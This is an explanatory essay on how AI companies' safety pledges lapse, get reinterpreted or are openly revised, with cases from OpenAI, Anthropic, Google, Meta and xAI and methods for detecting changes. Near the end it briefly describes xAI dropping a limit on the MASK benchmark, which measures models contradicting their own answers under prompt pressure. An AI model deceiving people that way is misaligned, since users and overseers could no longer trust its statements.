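# How AI companies' pledges fail: silent lapse, reinterpretation and announced revision

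## What AI companies promise, and how outsiders can see a promise change

Companies that develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, make public pledges about how they will test those models, which uses they will allow and what they will disclose. A pledge is a company's public commitment to do or not do something, whether or not the law enforces it. Most of these pledges are voluntary. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of the pledged practices into legal requirements. A company can therefore usually change a pledge on its own, and several have.

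AI companies differ in how openly they change their promises. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026), a study of how much change in safety policies goes unannounced, found that by late March 2025 Meta had replaced the published file of its Frontier AI Framework with a different one that had the same version number, 1.1. The new file lacked the words "most advanced" and "match or" in the statement of scope, so the policy no longer covered models that equal the leading ones without exceeding them. Meta published no account of the edit. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, replaced its own safety policy, dropped a pledge to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, and explained its reasons at length. Both companies loosened a commitment, but outsiders could dispute Anthropic's change the day it was announced, while they could detect Meta's only if they had kept the old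 file.

### Five kinds of document

AI companies make their broadest pledges in mission statements and charters. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, opens many documents, including its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), with its mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Its 2018 charter is more specific in places. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did.

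Usage policies are the rules that customers accept when they use a model. They mainly bind the customer, but a company that bans a use outright also tells the public what it will not supply. OpenAI did this with its ban on military use, which it deleted in January 2024. Companies edit these policies often and are seldom obliged to warn anyone. Open Terms Archive's *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026) describes how internet platforms often change their terms with minimal, last-minute or no direct notice to users.

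Companies have also made joint commitments to governments. In July 2023 seven of them (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed a list of eight with the White House. They promised to

- test models before release, with outside experts as well as their own staff;
- share information about risks with governments and one another;
- protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft;
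- make it easy for third parties to find and report vulnerabilities;
- develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images;
- report publicly on what their models can do, where they fail and what they suit;
- do research on risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with large social problems, such as disease and climate change.

In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Harris (2024) called such agreements "positive steps" but insufficient, and cited them as evidence that self-regulation would not work.

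The commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024 are narrower and stricter. Sixteen organisations promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to define the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. The organisations also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

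A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it will do when a model reaches a set level of danger. These frameworks exist partly because of an earlier pledge, made at the Seoul summit, although Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published one before then.

Companies usually promise to publish model cards as part of a document about something else. A model card, or system card, is a report on how a company tested a model, what the model can do and what risks the testers found. In its April 2025 blog post *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI wrote that it would "continue to publish our Preparedness findings with each frontier model release". Anthropic's safety framework and the White House list contain similar promises. A company can drop a promise made in a blog post without amending anything. It can leave the post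 online with its old date and release the next model without a card.

| Document | Who writes it | Who can change it | Version number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission statement or charter | Founders and board | The board, with a shareholder vote if the wording is in the certificate of incorporation | No |
| Usage policy | The company | The company, at any time | Seldom; usually an effective date |
| Commitment to governments | Companies and governments together | No signatory alone | No, only the date of the agreement |
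| Safety framework | The company | The company, usually with approval from senior management or the board | Usually; some carry only a date |
| Promise to publish model cards | The company, inside another document | Whoever can change that document | Only if the other document has one |

### How a safety framework works

Safety frameworks go by many names. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scores the frameworks of twelve companies, sets out the logic they should share. If a measure of risk reaches a set level, a measure of protection must reach a matching level, and a company that cannot provide that protection should pause development or deployment until it can. The level of model ability that triggers this rule is called a capability threshold.

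OpenAI's rule on cyberattacks is a good example because a model has since triggered it. The company tracks three areas of capability (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself) and defines two thresholds in each, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, one way for a model to reach Critical is to find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. To apply the rule, staff run the tests, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

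In August 2026 the condition appeared to be met. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company had paused work on a model named Astra because it might have reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that Astra was the first OpenAI model to meet the threshold and that it needed stronger safeguards. The rule therefore had some effect on what OpenAI did. According to Constantin, however, OpenAI also announced in its August statement that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building.

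Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. Its early versions use AI Safety Levels (ASL), which are modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens and require stricter safeguards at each level. ASL-2 was the baseline when version 2.0 appeared in October 2024. Under that version, as the policy's web page describes it (Anthropic, 2026), if a model reached certain capability thresholds, the company had to move up to the ASL-3 Security Standard, which concerns protection against theft, the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, which concerns misuse, or both. Anthropic also outlined how it meant to meet the Deployment Standard, with access controls, real-time filters, slower monitoring after the fact and a rapid response to newly found ways around the safeguards. It labelled this plan "non-binding", so the pledge covered only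 the standard and not the measures for reaching it. Version 3.0, of February 2026, rewrote the whole policy and added two regular publications, a roadmap of safety goals and a report on the risks of all deployed models.

Google DeepMind calls its policy the Frontier Safety Framework and its thresholds critical capability levels. Zhu lists four versions, dated May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026.

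Laws have begun to regulate these texts. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework. If they materially modify it, they must publish the new version within thirty days, with a justification. Fines can reach $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed.

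One effect is that a company may now have two frameworks. OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework*, of May 2026, as its framework under the California law. It keeps the older Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the newer document covers harm starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Given OpenAI's designation, California's penalties would seem to apply to the newer document, but the halt at the Critical threshold is in the older one.

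### How outsiders detect a change

Outsiders can start with the company's own account of a revision, such as a changelog or a redline. A changelog lists what changed, usually at the back of the document or on the page that hosts it. A redline is a copy of the new text with every insertion and deletion marked. Anthropic publishes both, and has promised to log all further changes to its policy on the web page and in the policy itself.

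Readers can learn from a changelog only what its author chose to include. In the entry for version 3.3 (May 2026), Anthropic wrote that it had revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Readers can tell from this which threshold changed and the reason given, but not whether it went up or down.

A redline shows every edit, but the reader has to work out which ones matter. Zhu counted fifteen edits in the redline between versions 3.0 and 3.1 of Anthropic's policy. Six were editorial, such as a new date, and the other nine amounted to five changes in Anthropic's commitments. For two of the five, Anthropic did not publicly state the direction of the change. A redline also compares a document only with its previous version, so a commitment that has moved to another document looks the same as one that has been dropped. The company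 decides when to issue a redline, and Anthropic did so for version 2.2 and for every update from 3.1 to 3.4, but not for version 3.0, the policy's largest revision.

Anyone who has both texts can make a redline with ordinary software, but the old text is harder to get. The usual source is the Wayback Machine, the nonprofit Internet Archive's collection of dated copies of web pages, which supplied fourteen of the files in Zhu's collection. It has copies only from days when its software or a user saved the page, so an outsider can often tell only that an edit was made between the dates of two copies. Other pages are never archived. Anthropic publishes a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, on a separate portal and has withdrawn the three earlier versions from it. The changelog describes what changed in each version, but Zhu could not check the descriptions against the texts.

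File hashes can reveal swaps like Meta's, where the name and version number stay the same. A hash is a short string that a standard procedure computes from a file's contents, and changing a single character produces a different string. Zhu recorded a hash for every file retrieved and identified nine that companies had replaced at the same address or under the same version label. Most of the changes were trivial. Google DeepMind, for example, corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, and Anthropic added a link. Zhu coded only Meta's new file as altering commitments. A changed hash is therefore only a reason to compare the two files, and detecting the change requires having recorded the earlier hash. Hashes also work badly on ordinary web pages, whose underlying code can differ between visits even when the text is the same.

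There is a more formal record for mission statements. Nonprofits in the United States describe their mission in a public yearly return, Form 990. The foundation that controls OpenAI is a nonprofit, so readers can compare the wording from year to year. The method is slow, because a nonprofit with an extension can file its return for a calendar year as late as the following November. It also covers few companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are businesses and do not file Form 990.

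Some groups track changes to company documents continuously. The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit that began work in early 2024 and relies largely on unpaid volunteers, runs the AI Policy Watchtower, a log of edits to AI companies' policy documents that includes edits the companies did not announce. The log is good evidence that particular edits happened, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are because, as Zhu points out, it has no defined measure and no test of reliability. Automated monitors have wider coverage. Open Terms Archive's *GenAI EU* collection has checked 56 sets of terms from twelve AI services twice a day since November 2025. It checks only the terms on its list, which may well not include a safety framework published as a PDF. Monitors can also stop. Open Terms Archive's *Generative AI Contrib* collection, which volunteers had taken over from a university research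 project, tracked 48 services from September 2023 until it stopped on 1 December 2025.

All of these methods compare texts, so they miss cases where a company abandons a pledge without changing its text. A few researchers have looked at conduct instead. Yunlang Dai and colleagues (2025) built AI Watchman, a system that asks models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek about more than 400 social issues and records over time which issues the models refuse to write about. They found that shifts in refusals can reveal changes in company policy, including unannounced ones. This method can check rules about what a model will say, but not whether a company ran a promised test. For a promised publication, somebody has to know the due date and look for it, as The Midas Project did with a tracker for the sixteen organisations that signed at Seoul.

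## The ways a pledge can fail, defined and told apart

A pledge has failed when it no longer binds the company as it did at the start. Readers can detect some failures by comparing two versions of the text, and others only by comparing the text with what the company did. They can classify nearly all failures by asking three questions in order.

1. Did the words change?
2. If so, did the company say what changed and in which direction?
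3. If not, does the company's conduct still match what an informed reader would have taken the words to require on the day they appeared?

| Did the words change? | What the company said or did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, and the pledge is weaker | It said what changed and in which direction | Announced revision |
| Yes, and the pledge is weaker | It named the topic or section, but not how it changed or in which direction | Partly announced change |
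| Yes, and the pledge is weaker | It did not mention the change | Quiet edit (a silent lapse) |
| No | It acts as the words first required | The pledge still binds |
| No | It did the promised thing late or never, and offered no new reading of the words | Missed deadline (a silent lapse) |
| No | It gave a term a new meaning, which excuses conduct that the earlier meaning ruled out | Reinterpretation |

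A commitment's words count as changed only if what it requires has changed. Zhu, who drew this line for hundreds of commitments, treats a change as material if it alters a commitment's scope, the threshold that triggers it, who has to act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a given result. Renumbering and rewording that keeps the same force do not count. If a company promises to test for risks "including" cyberattacks and later drops cyberattacks from the list, the change is material because the list fixed what the tests had to cover. If the list had begun with "for example", dropping an item would not have changed the requirement.

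A revision that makes a pledge stricter is not a failure. Some revisions tighten one part of a pledge and loosen another. Zhu counts these as weakenings and flags them, which makes sense here too because the loosened part no longer binds the company.

The second question is about the company's own publications, so an employee's personal post does not count. Neither does a line such as "various clarifications", which could describe any edit. Zhu sorts changes into announced, partly announced and silent in much the same way. In a typical partly announced change, a company goes from testing every three months to testing once a year but writes only "updated our testing schedule" in its changelog.

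The third question depends on an imagined reader who has read the whole document, including footnotes and definitions, knows how people in the field used its terms at the time, and has not heard any explanation the company gave later. If outsiders judged conduct by a term's current meaning, a company could make its conduct match its pledge by redefining the term. Using the original meaning prevents this, but somebody has to find out what that meaning was, from other documents of the period or from what the company told journalists and lawmakers.

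The same table also covers broken bans, although a ban has no due date. Suppose a company has promised never to supply a certain kind of customer, leaves the promise online and signs a contract with such a customer anyway. If it says nothing, the pledge has silently lapsed, just as it does when a company fails to publish a promised report. If it argues that this customer falls outside the ban, it has reinterpreted the pledge. Outsiders may be unable to tell the two apart until the company explains itself, because it may have forgotten its promise or may have a private reading of it.

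One pledge can also fail several times. A company might miss a February deadline, quietly change the date to "later this year" in April, and announce in June that it has dropped the promise. Anyone who looked only at the June announcement would see a candid, announced revision, so each step needs its own entry.

### Five invented hard cases

**A promise becomes a recommendation.** Suppose a company's policy says it will commission an outside audit every year. In the next version, nearly the same sentence appears under the heading "Recommendations for the industry". The heading is part of the text, and it turns the duty into advice. Zhu ranks obligations by their verbs, from "will" at the top through "aim to" and "may" to "recommend" at the bottom, so this commitment has moved from the highest rank to the lowest. Under the definitions used here, the change is an announced revision if the company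 wrote that it had moved the audit into its recommendations, and a quiet edit if it wrote only that it had reorganised the document.

A pledge that moves to a different binding document is harder to classify. Zhu classes a commitment as relocated if it survives only in a companion document, and groups relocations with weakenings. But if the second document requires the same audit with the same force, the pledge has become harder to find but has not failed.

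**A change appears only in the appendix.** A company publishes a new policy with a post that lists the improvements. The post doesn't mention that the company now tests models every six months instead of every three, but a changelog at the back of the policy does. This is an announced revision, because the changelog is part of the company's account. That classification is rather generous to the company, which could put every tightening in the post and every loosening at the back. The definitions depend on whether a reader could learn of the change from the company, not on how likely anyone was to find it. If the appendix held only the new rule, with no sign of an earlier one, the change would be a quiet edit.

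Suppose a company promises a safety framework by 1 February and publishes two pages of general principles on 31 January. It has met the date, but whether it has kept the pledge depends on what an informed reader would have understood by "safety framework". The Seoul commitments called for risk thresholds, so under them two pages without any are not the promised document. By presenting them as one, the company has given the term a weaker meaning, which makes this a reinterpretation. *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2010) describes people who "exploit the letter of the rule while violating its spirit", which fits this company well.

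A reader would have had little to judge the two pages against if the company had promised a framework without describing its contents, before anyone had published one. Many real cases will fall between these extremes. The definitions identify the relevant evidence, such as other companies' frameworks at the time, but they don't specify how much substance a framework needs to fulfil the pledge.

**A term was vague from the start.** If a company promises "appropriate" safeguards against "severe" risks and later releases a model with light safeguards, an informed reader could not show that the original words forbade it. By the table, the pledge still binds, but it never required much. Stelling and colleagues found a lot of wording like this in their study of twelve companies. None scored as high as 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and the thresholds often relied on words like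 "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. Most of the companies also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for large steps like pausing development.

Calling all of this reinterpretation would exaggerate how often companies change what their words mean. Still, even a vague term excludes something, since a company with no safeguards could hardly claim to have appropriate ones. That extreme case is clear under the definitions, but most others require judgement.

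**The company only ever implied the promise.** A company publishes a system card with every model for three years without ever promising to, then stops. Researchers may have come to depend on the cards, but no pledge has failed, because a pledge is a public statement and the company made none. A pledge would have failed if the company's policy had included the sentence "We publish a system card with each model." Zhu treats such present-tense descriptions as commitments of the strongest kind, because companies use that tense in policy documents to state standing rules. The definitions don't settle whether looser remarks count, such as a chief executive telling an interviewer that the company would never release a model without a card. Whether that commits the company depends on whether the executive was speaking for it.

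An outsider who counts only public statements will miss some changes. Mahoney and Thelen point out that formal rules rest on shared, unwritten assumptions, and that when these assumptions shift, an institution can change in practice while its rules stay the same.

### Displacement, layering, drift and conversion

Political scientists have studied the similar problem of how laws and public programmes can change while appearing stable. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, argued that most American social programmes had survived attempts to cut them but protected people less than before, because they had not kept up with changes in work and family life. Streeck and Thelen (2005), in *Beyond Continuity*, classified the types of gradual change in institutions, and Mahoney and Thelen built on that typology with four modes of change.

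Displacement replaces old rules with new ones, while layering adds new rules on top of the old ones or beside them. European conservatives used layering when they could not dismantle public pension schemes but were able to add voluntary private ones.

In drift, the rules stay the same while a change in circumstances alters their effect. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) gives the example of the US minimum wage, which is not tied to inflation and so loses value as prices rise unless Congress raises it. In conversion, the rules also stay the same, but people use them for a new purpose. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 to break up business trusts that were "in restraint of trade", and corporations later persuaded federal courts that the phrase covered union organising.

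| Mode of change | What happens to the rule | Nearest way for a pledge to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace it | Announced revision, partly announced change or quiet edit |
| Layering | It stays, with new rules added | The same three, if the addition weakens it; otherwise none |
| Drift | It stays, but circumstances change or nobody upholds it | Missed deadline, if the cause is neglect; otherwise none |
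| Conversion | It stays, but people use it for something else | Reinterpretation |

Conversion and reinterpretation match best. In both, the text stays the same, but somebody gives a phrase a meaning that its first readers would not have expected. Missed deadlines resemble drift caused by neglect. Mahoney and Thelen cite American workplace safety law, which some administrations have enforced far more vigorously than others without any change in the statute.

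The four modes fit quiet edits less well, because they don't distinguish disclosed changes from undisclosed ones. Meta replaced its framework file without comment and Anthropic explained its rewrite at length, but both did what Hacker calls revision, the formal reform or replacement of a policy. For Hacker, hidden change is change without formal revision. That makes sense for laws, which legislatures amend in public, but a company can formally rewrite its policy without telling anyone.

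The three questions miss drift caused by circumstances. Suppose a company promises outside tests for every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Better methods then produce equally dangerous models with a tenth of that amount. The company can keep its promise exactly as written while the promise covers fewer and fewer of the models that matter. By the table, this pledge still binds. Hacker argues that much drift is deliberate, since opponents of a programme can weaken it just by blocking updates. A company can likewise weaken its own pledge by choosing not to update it. OpenAI said it rewrote its framework in August 2026 because the framework no longer fitted the company's systems, which comes close to describing drift.

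The comparison breaks down because the two cases differ in who writes the rule and who has to follow it. Mahoney and Thelen stress that the people who apply a rule are often not the ones who designed it, and that they can expand it as well as weaken it. In 1964, for example, Congress deliberately created a weak agency to deal with workplace discrimination. The agency's officials then brought cases with civil rights groups, and the courts read the law so broadly that it became one of the world's strongest affirmative action regimes.

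An outside judge can also reject a new interpretation. Thelen (2009), in *Institutional Change in Advanced Political Economies*, describes a German law that lets workplaces depart from industry-wide wage agreements only "to the benefit of the worker". Employers argued in court that lower pay in return for job security met this test, but when Thelen wrote, the unions had won every time.

A company that reinterprets its own pledge wrote the rule, is bound by it and is usually the only judge of what it means. It can act on its new reading without persuading a court, and critics who disagree cannot overrule it. One partial exception is that California can now fine a company for violating its own safety framework, which may let courts help decide what the framework means. Another is commitments to governments, which are written by several parties and so are closer to the political cases.

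The theory's predictions are also hard to apply to company pledges. Mahoney and Thelen expect the mode of change to depend on how easily a rule's defenders can block changes and how much discretion the rule leaves to those who apply it. Few outsiders can block a company from changing its own pledge, so Mahoney and Thelen's account implies displacement for precise pledges and conversion for loosely worded ones. Hacker uses similar variables, but that scheme implies layering for precise pledges and formal revision for loose ones. The four modes are therefore more useful here for describing changes than for predicting them.

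In the book's *Introduction*, Streeck and Thelen (2005) criticised scholars for treating every change they observed as a minor adjustment that kept the existing system going, a warning that does apply to companies. A company can accurately describe each of ten revisions as a small update, even though the last version requires far less than the first. Comparing a new version with the original pledge, as well as with the version just before it, can reveal this larger change.

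### Is an announced revision a failure?

There is a good case that announced revision is not a failure. Many policies have a revision clause, which sets out how and when the company may change them. A company with such a clause has promised only to follow the policy until it is amended, and it keeps that promise if it amends the policy by the stated procedure. Drift is another reason to allow revision, because a threshold that the company could never update would become irrelevant.

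The opposing argument is that a promise to pause matters most when pausing becomes expensive. If a company can drop the promise at that point, the promise did little to constrain it, however openly the company explains the decision.

The definitions avoid this problem because they apply to one commitment at a time. When a company announces that it will no longer pause, its commitment to pause no longer binds it and has therefore failed, but its commitment to revise the policy only by a stated procedure may be intact. A requirement has not failed if a revision leaves it equally strong or makes it stronger.

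A pledge can fail without the company doing anything wrong. If a new law forbade a company to publish test results it had promised to release, the pledge would fail, but few people would blame the company. A company could also keep every word of a vague pledge and still do wrong by releasing a model it knew to be dangerous.

Zhu defines a silent change by what outsiders can see in the public record, and warns readers not to take silence for concealment. The person who wrote the changelog may not have known about a colleague's edit. Calling a change a quiet edit means that the pledge became weaker and the company's account left this out. A claim about motive needs separate evidence, such as internal messages or testimony. A change counts as an announced revision whether or not announcing it releases the company from its promise, which is a moral question.

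## Quiet edits to websites and policies

When a company changes a pledge on a web page, the old wording usually disappears from public view. In some of the cases below, the company made the edit without announcing it. In others, it announced an update but left one of the changes out of its description.

### OpenAI's ban on military use

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited activity with a "high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". OpenAI then rewrote the page to prohibit using the service "to harm yourself or others", with developing or using weapons as an example, and removed the mention of the military. Journalists noticed within days, and The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) compared the two versions.

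OpenAI's old policy banned military use in general, so on a plain reading it excluded an army's procurement software as well as its targeting systems. The new policy bans only harmful acts. OpenAI said it had rewritten the page to make it "clearer" and "more readable", which could describe almost any edit. Because this explanation didn't mention that a ban had been removed, the deletion counts as a quiet edit under the definitions used here.

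OpenAI's explanation changed somewhat when reporters asked. Niko Felix, a spokesperson, first told The Intercept that a broad principle like "Don't harm others" was easy to grasp and apply, and declined to say whether it ruled out all military use. In a later email, Felix wrote that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the US military's research agency. Felix added that the update was meant to provide "clarity and the ability to have these discussions". The old text had hindered those discussions, so readability was probably not the only reason for the edit.

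The ban may never have been very strong. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the rule, and by January 2024 some US military personnel seemed to be using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, predicted that the narrower wording would let OpenAI support military operations as long as its product was not itself a weapon.

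OpenAI has since worked with the military openly. In December 2024 it announced a partnership with Anduril, a defence manufacturer, on counter-drone systems. The US Defense Department awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025, and in February 2026 the company agreed to supply models for the department's classified networks.

### Anthropic's White House commitments

Anthropic's best-known quiet edit is milder, because the company removed its own copy of a pledge and could not change the original text.

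In November 2024 Anthropic opened a web page to track its voluntary commitments. MLex's *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* reported 72 promises over sixteen months, going back to July 2023, when Anthropic and six other companies reached an agreement with the White House. On 27 February 2025 Anthropic launched a broader Transparency Hub. In the launch post, Anthropic wrote of "raising the bar on transparency" and did not mention the White House.

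A few days later The Midas Project reported that several of the White House commitments were gone from the site, including promises to share information about AI risks with industry and government and to research bias and discrimination. Anthropic had kept a separate set of Biden-era commitments on sexual abuse imagery. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*, Anthropic had deleted the other commitments the week before, apparently without notice. That was about the time of the relaunch, so the text may simply have been lost in the redesign.

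People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied to The Midas Project on X. Clark wrote that "this isn't a change in substance" and that the company still followed the commitments and was working on a fix.

The commitments returned, at least in part. Anthropic's edition of 28 August 2025 lists them fourth among eight sets of voluntary commitments. They may have returned well before then, since an archived copy from Anthropic has the same list under the date 19 November 2024. That date must be outdated, however, because the copy uses the Transparency Hub name and mentions a research project that began in February 2025.

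The 2023 White House agreement returned to the page as an entry in a list. Each topic on the page ends with a line naming related commitments, but in the August 2025 edition none of those lines names the agreement, even under the heading on sharing information about risks. The same is true of the edition Anthropic published on 23 July 2026. Readers can learn that Anthropic made the commitments, but those lines don't show which of its practices are supposed to fulfil them.

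In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the September text for a second group of companies, the signatories intend their promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Deleting a web page that carries a copy of the pledge therefore does not end it, but does make it easier to forget, particularly as the original is now in an archive of a former president's website.

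### OpenAI's mission in its tax filings

Simon Willison, a software developer, compared the mission statements in the tax returns of OpenAI's nonprofit parent for 2016 to 2024 and found six different wordings (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*).

| Tax years | Main change | What the mission says about safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, 2017 | Original text | OpenAI wants to "help the world build safe AI technology" |
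| 2018, 2019 | Drops the sentence about building AI "as part of a larger community" and sharing plans openly | Unchanged |
| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity" | Unchanged |
| 2021 | "Digital intelligence" becomes "general-purpose artificial intelligence" | OpenAI's goal is to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" |
| 2022, 2023 | Adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" | Both "safely" and "safe" |
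| 2024 | One sentence replaces the whole text | Nothing |

The 2024 version reads: "OpenAIs mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity." Sam Altman, the chief executive, signed the return on 17 November 2025. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, was the first to notice the change. It became news in February 2026.

Some of that news was wrong. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that "safely" had been in every earlier filing, but the wordings listed in the article show that the word first appeared in the return for 2022, so it was there for only two years. Every mission statement before 2024 did refer to safety in some way, usually with the phrase "safe AI technology", and the 2024 statement does not. The headline should also give the number of changes as five, since the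 article lists six wordings.

The new sentence uses almost the same words as the opening of OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, which also defines artificial general intelligence (AGI). The charter then says that OpenAI will try to build "safe and beneficial" AGI itself. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 omits that second part, but its account of the year's activities still uses the old language, referring to AI "that safely benefits humanity".

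Ebrahim believes the edit is a sign that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of safety. The filings alone can't prove that, because a lawyer who only wanted the return to match the charter would have written the same sentence. Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that, as its mission evolved, "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal".

The edit still matters because the tax authorities can use the mission statement to judge whether a nonprofit is keeping to its purpose, as Willison points out. Ebrahim argues that boards will be hard to hold accountable for safety if the mission omits it. OpenAI also dropped the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" from the 2024 text, though it had been in every earlier version. That may be the more revealing deletion, because OpenAI had just restructured to give investors ordinary shares.

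The change in the 2018 tax return attracted much less attention, although it removed something more specific. Until then OpenAI had written that "we want to openly share our plans and capabilities along the way". This was a weak promise, since it expressed a wish rather than a commitment. OpenAI had also given the public some warning in its 2018 charter, where it said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much it published. Someone reading only the tax returns would have had to notice that the sentence was missing.

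### Changes missing from an announced update

In 2018, after employees protested a Pentagon contract, Google published AI principles with a section called "AI applications we will not pursue". The section ruled out weapons, surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", technologies likely to cause overall harm, and anything that violated international law and human rights. On 4 February 2025, Google replaced the principles with a version that has no such section. Google now promises human oversight and due diligence to keep its work in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

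James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two senior Google executives, presented the new principles in a blog post the same day. They described the new structure, argued that democracies should lead in AI, and called on companies and governments with shared values to build AI that, among other things, "supports national security". They did not say that Google had dropped its list of exclusions. Reporters who compared the two versions found the deletion within hours.

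Google only partly announced the change. It told readers that the principles were changing and gave a broad reason, but did not say which commitments it had removed. A careful reader might have guessed the direction of the change from the remark about national security, but could not have learned from the post that the principles had included a ban on weapons. In July 2025 Google received a Defense Department contract with the same $200 million ceiling as OpenAI's.

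OpenAI published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025 with a changelog of twelve numbered items, some of them unflattering. In item 11, for instance, OpenAI says it may adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

None of the twelve mentions footnote 6, which Zhu uses as a prime example of a silent weakening. The footnote covers models that a developer makes by fine-tuning an existing model (training it further on narrower data), distilling it (training a smaller model to imitate it) or quantising it (storing its weights less precisely so that it costs less to run). It says these versions will ordinarily need no additional safety measures if the original model was below the High threshold. In the first version of the framework, from December 2023, OpenAI said it would run its tests on fine-tuned models as well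 as base models.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, spotted the difference within a day. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote his post that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but also his remark that he was happy overall to see the framework updated. They quote no reply from OpenAI on this point.

There is a reasonable case for part of the footnote, since a compressed copy of a harmless model is seldom more capable than the original. But developers often fine-tune a model to make it better at a particular task, and that task could be dangerous. OpenAI may have had a good answer to this, but it gave none in the changelog. The company replaced the file in June 2025, and Zhu found only typographical corrections. The footnote therefore remained until at least August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework.

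The changelog also omits a change to external testing. In 2023 OpenAI said it would "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models for testing. The 2025 version has only a clause that leaves third-party evaluation to OpenAI's discretion.

**Anthropic's next safety level.** In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to define the ASL-4 standard "by the time we reach ASL-3, and so on" for later levels. This would have committed the company to setting rules for a more dangerous class of model before it had such a model ready to sell.

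Anthropic dropped the promise in version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025. In the changelog at the back of the document, the company disclosed the decision and said its reason was that dangerous capabilities do not fall into neat levels. In the summary on its website, Anthropic described the new version as "minor updates". The summary mentions a new commitment to reconsider all capability thresholds whenever the company upgrades its safeguards, but not the promise this commitment replaced.

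Archived copies show that the changelog was there almost from the start. Zhu's copies of the document from 1 April and 2 April both include it. The only difference is that Anthropic removed the changelog's entry from the table of contents, which probably made it harder to find.

This counts as an announced revision, like the invented case of a change disclosed only in an appendix, but most people who read only the website would have missed it. Wider criticism came more than seven weeks later, on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without having set out a full ASL-4 standard. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 rewrite that had changed how the levels worked. The company correctly noted that it had published capability thresholds for ASL-4, but in 2023 it had also promised to define tests that would give early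 warning of those thresholds.

Anthropic was more direct elsewhere on the same web page. In its entry for version 2.2, dated 14 May 2025, it stated that the ASL-3 Security Standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders and that the earlier text had excluded a narrower group.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has revised its framework four times, counting drafts. Zhu found no changelog, post or statement about any of the revisions.

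The clearest loss was xAI's numerical limit on dishonesty. In the version of 30 December 2025, xAI said it would deploy a system only if it had "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK", a benchmark that measures how often a model, under pressure from a prompt, contradicts the answers it gives to neutral questions. xAI removed the limit in the version of 30 June 2026 and gave no figure in its place. It now applies "a systemic risk acceptance criteria" with a margin of security to decide whether each risk is acceptable. Zhu documented the change in September 2026.

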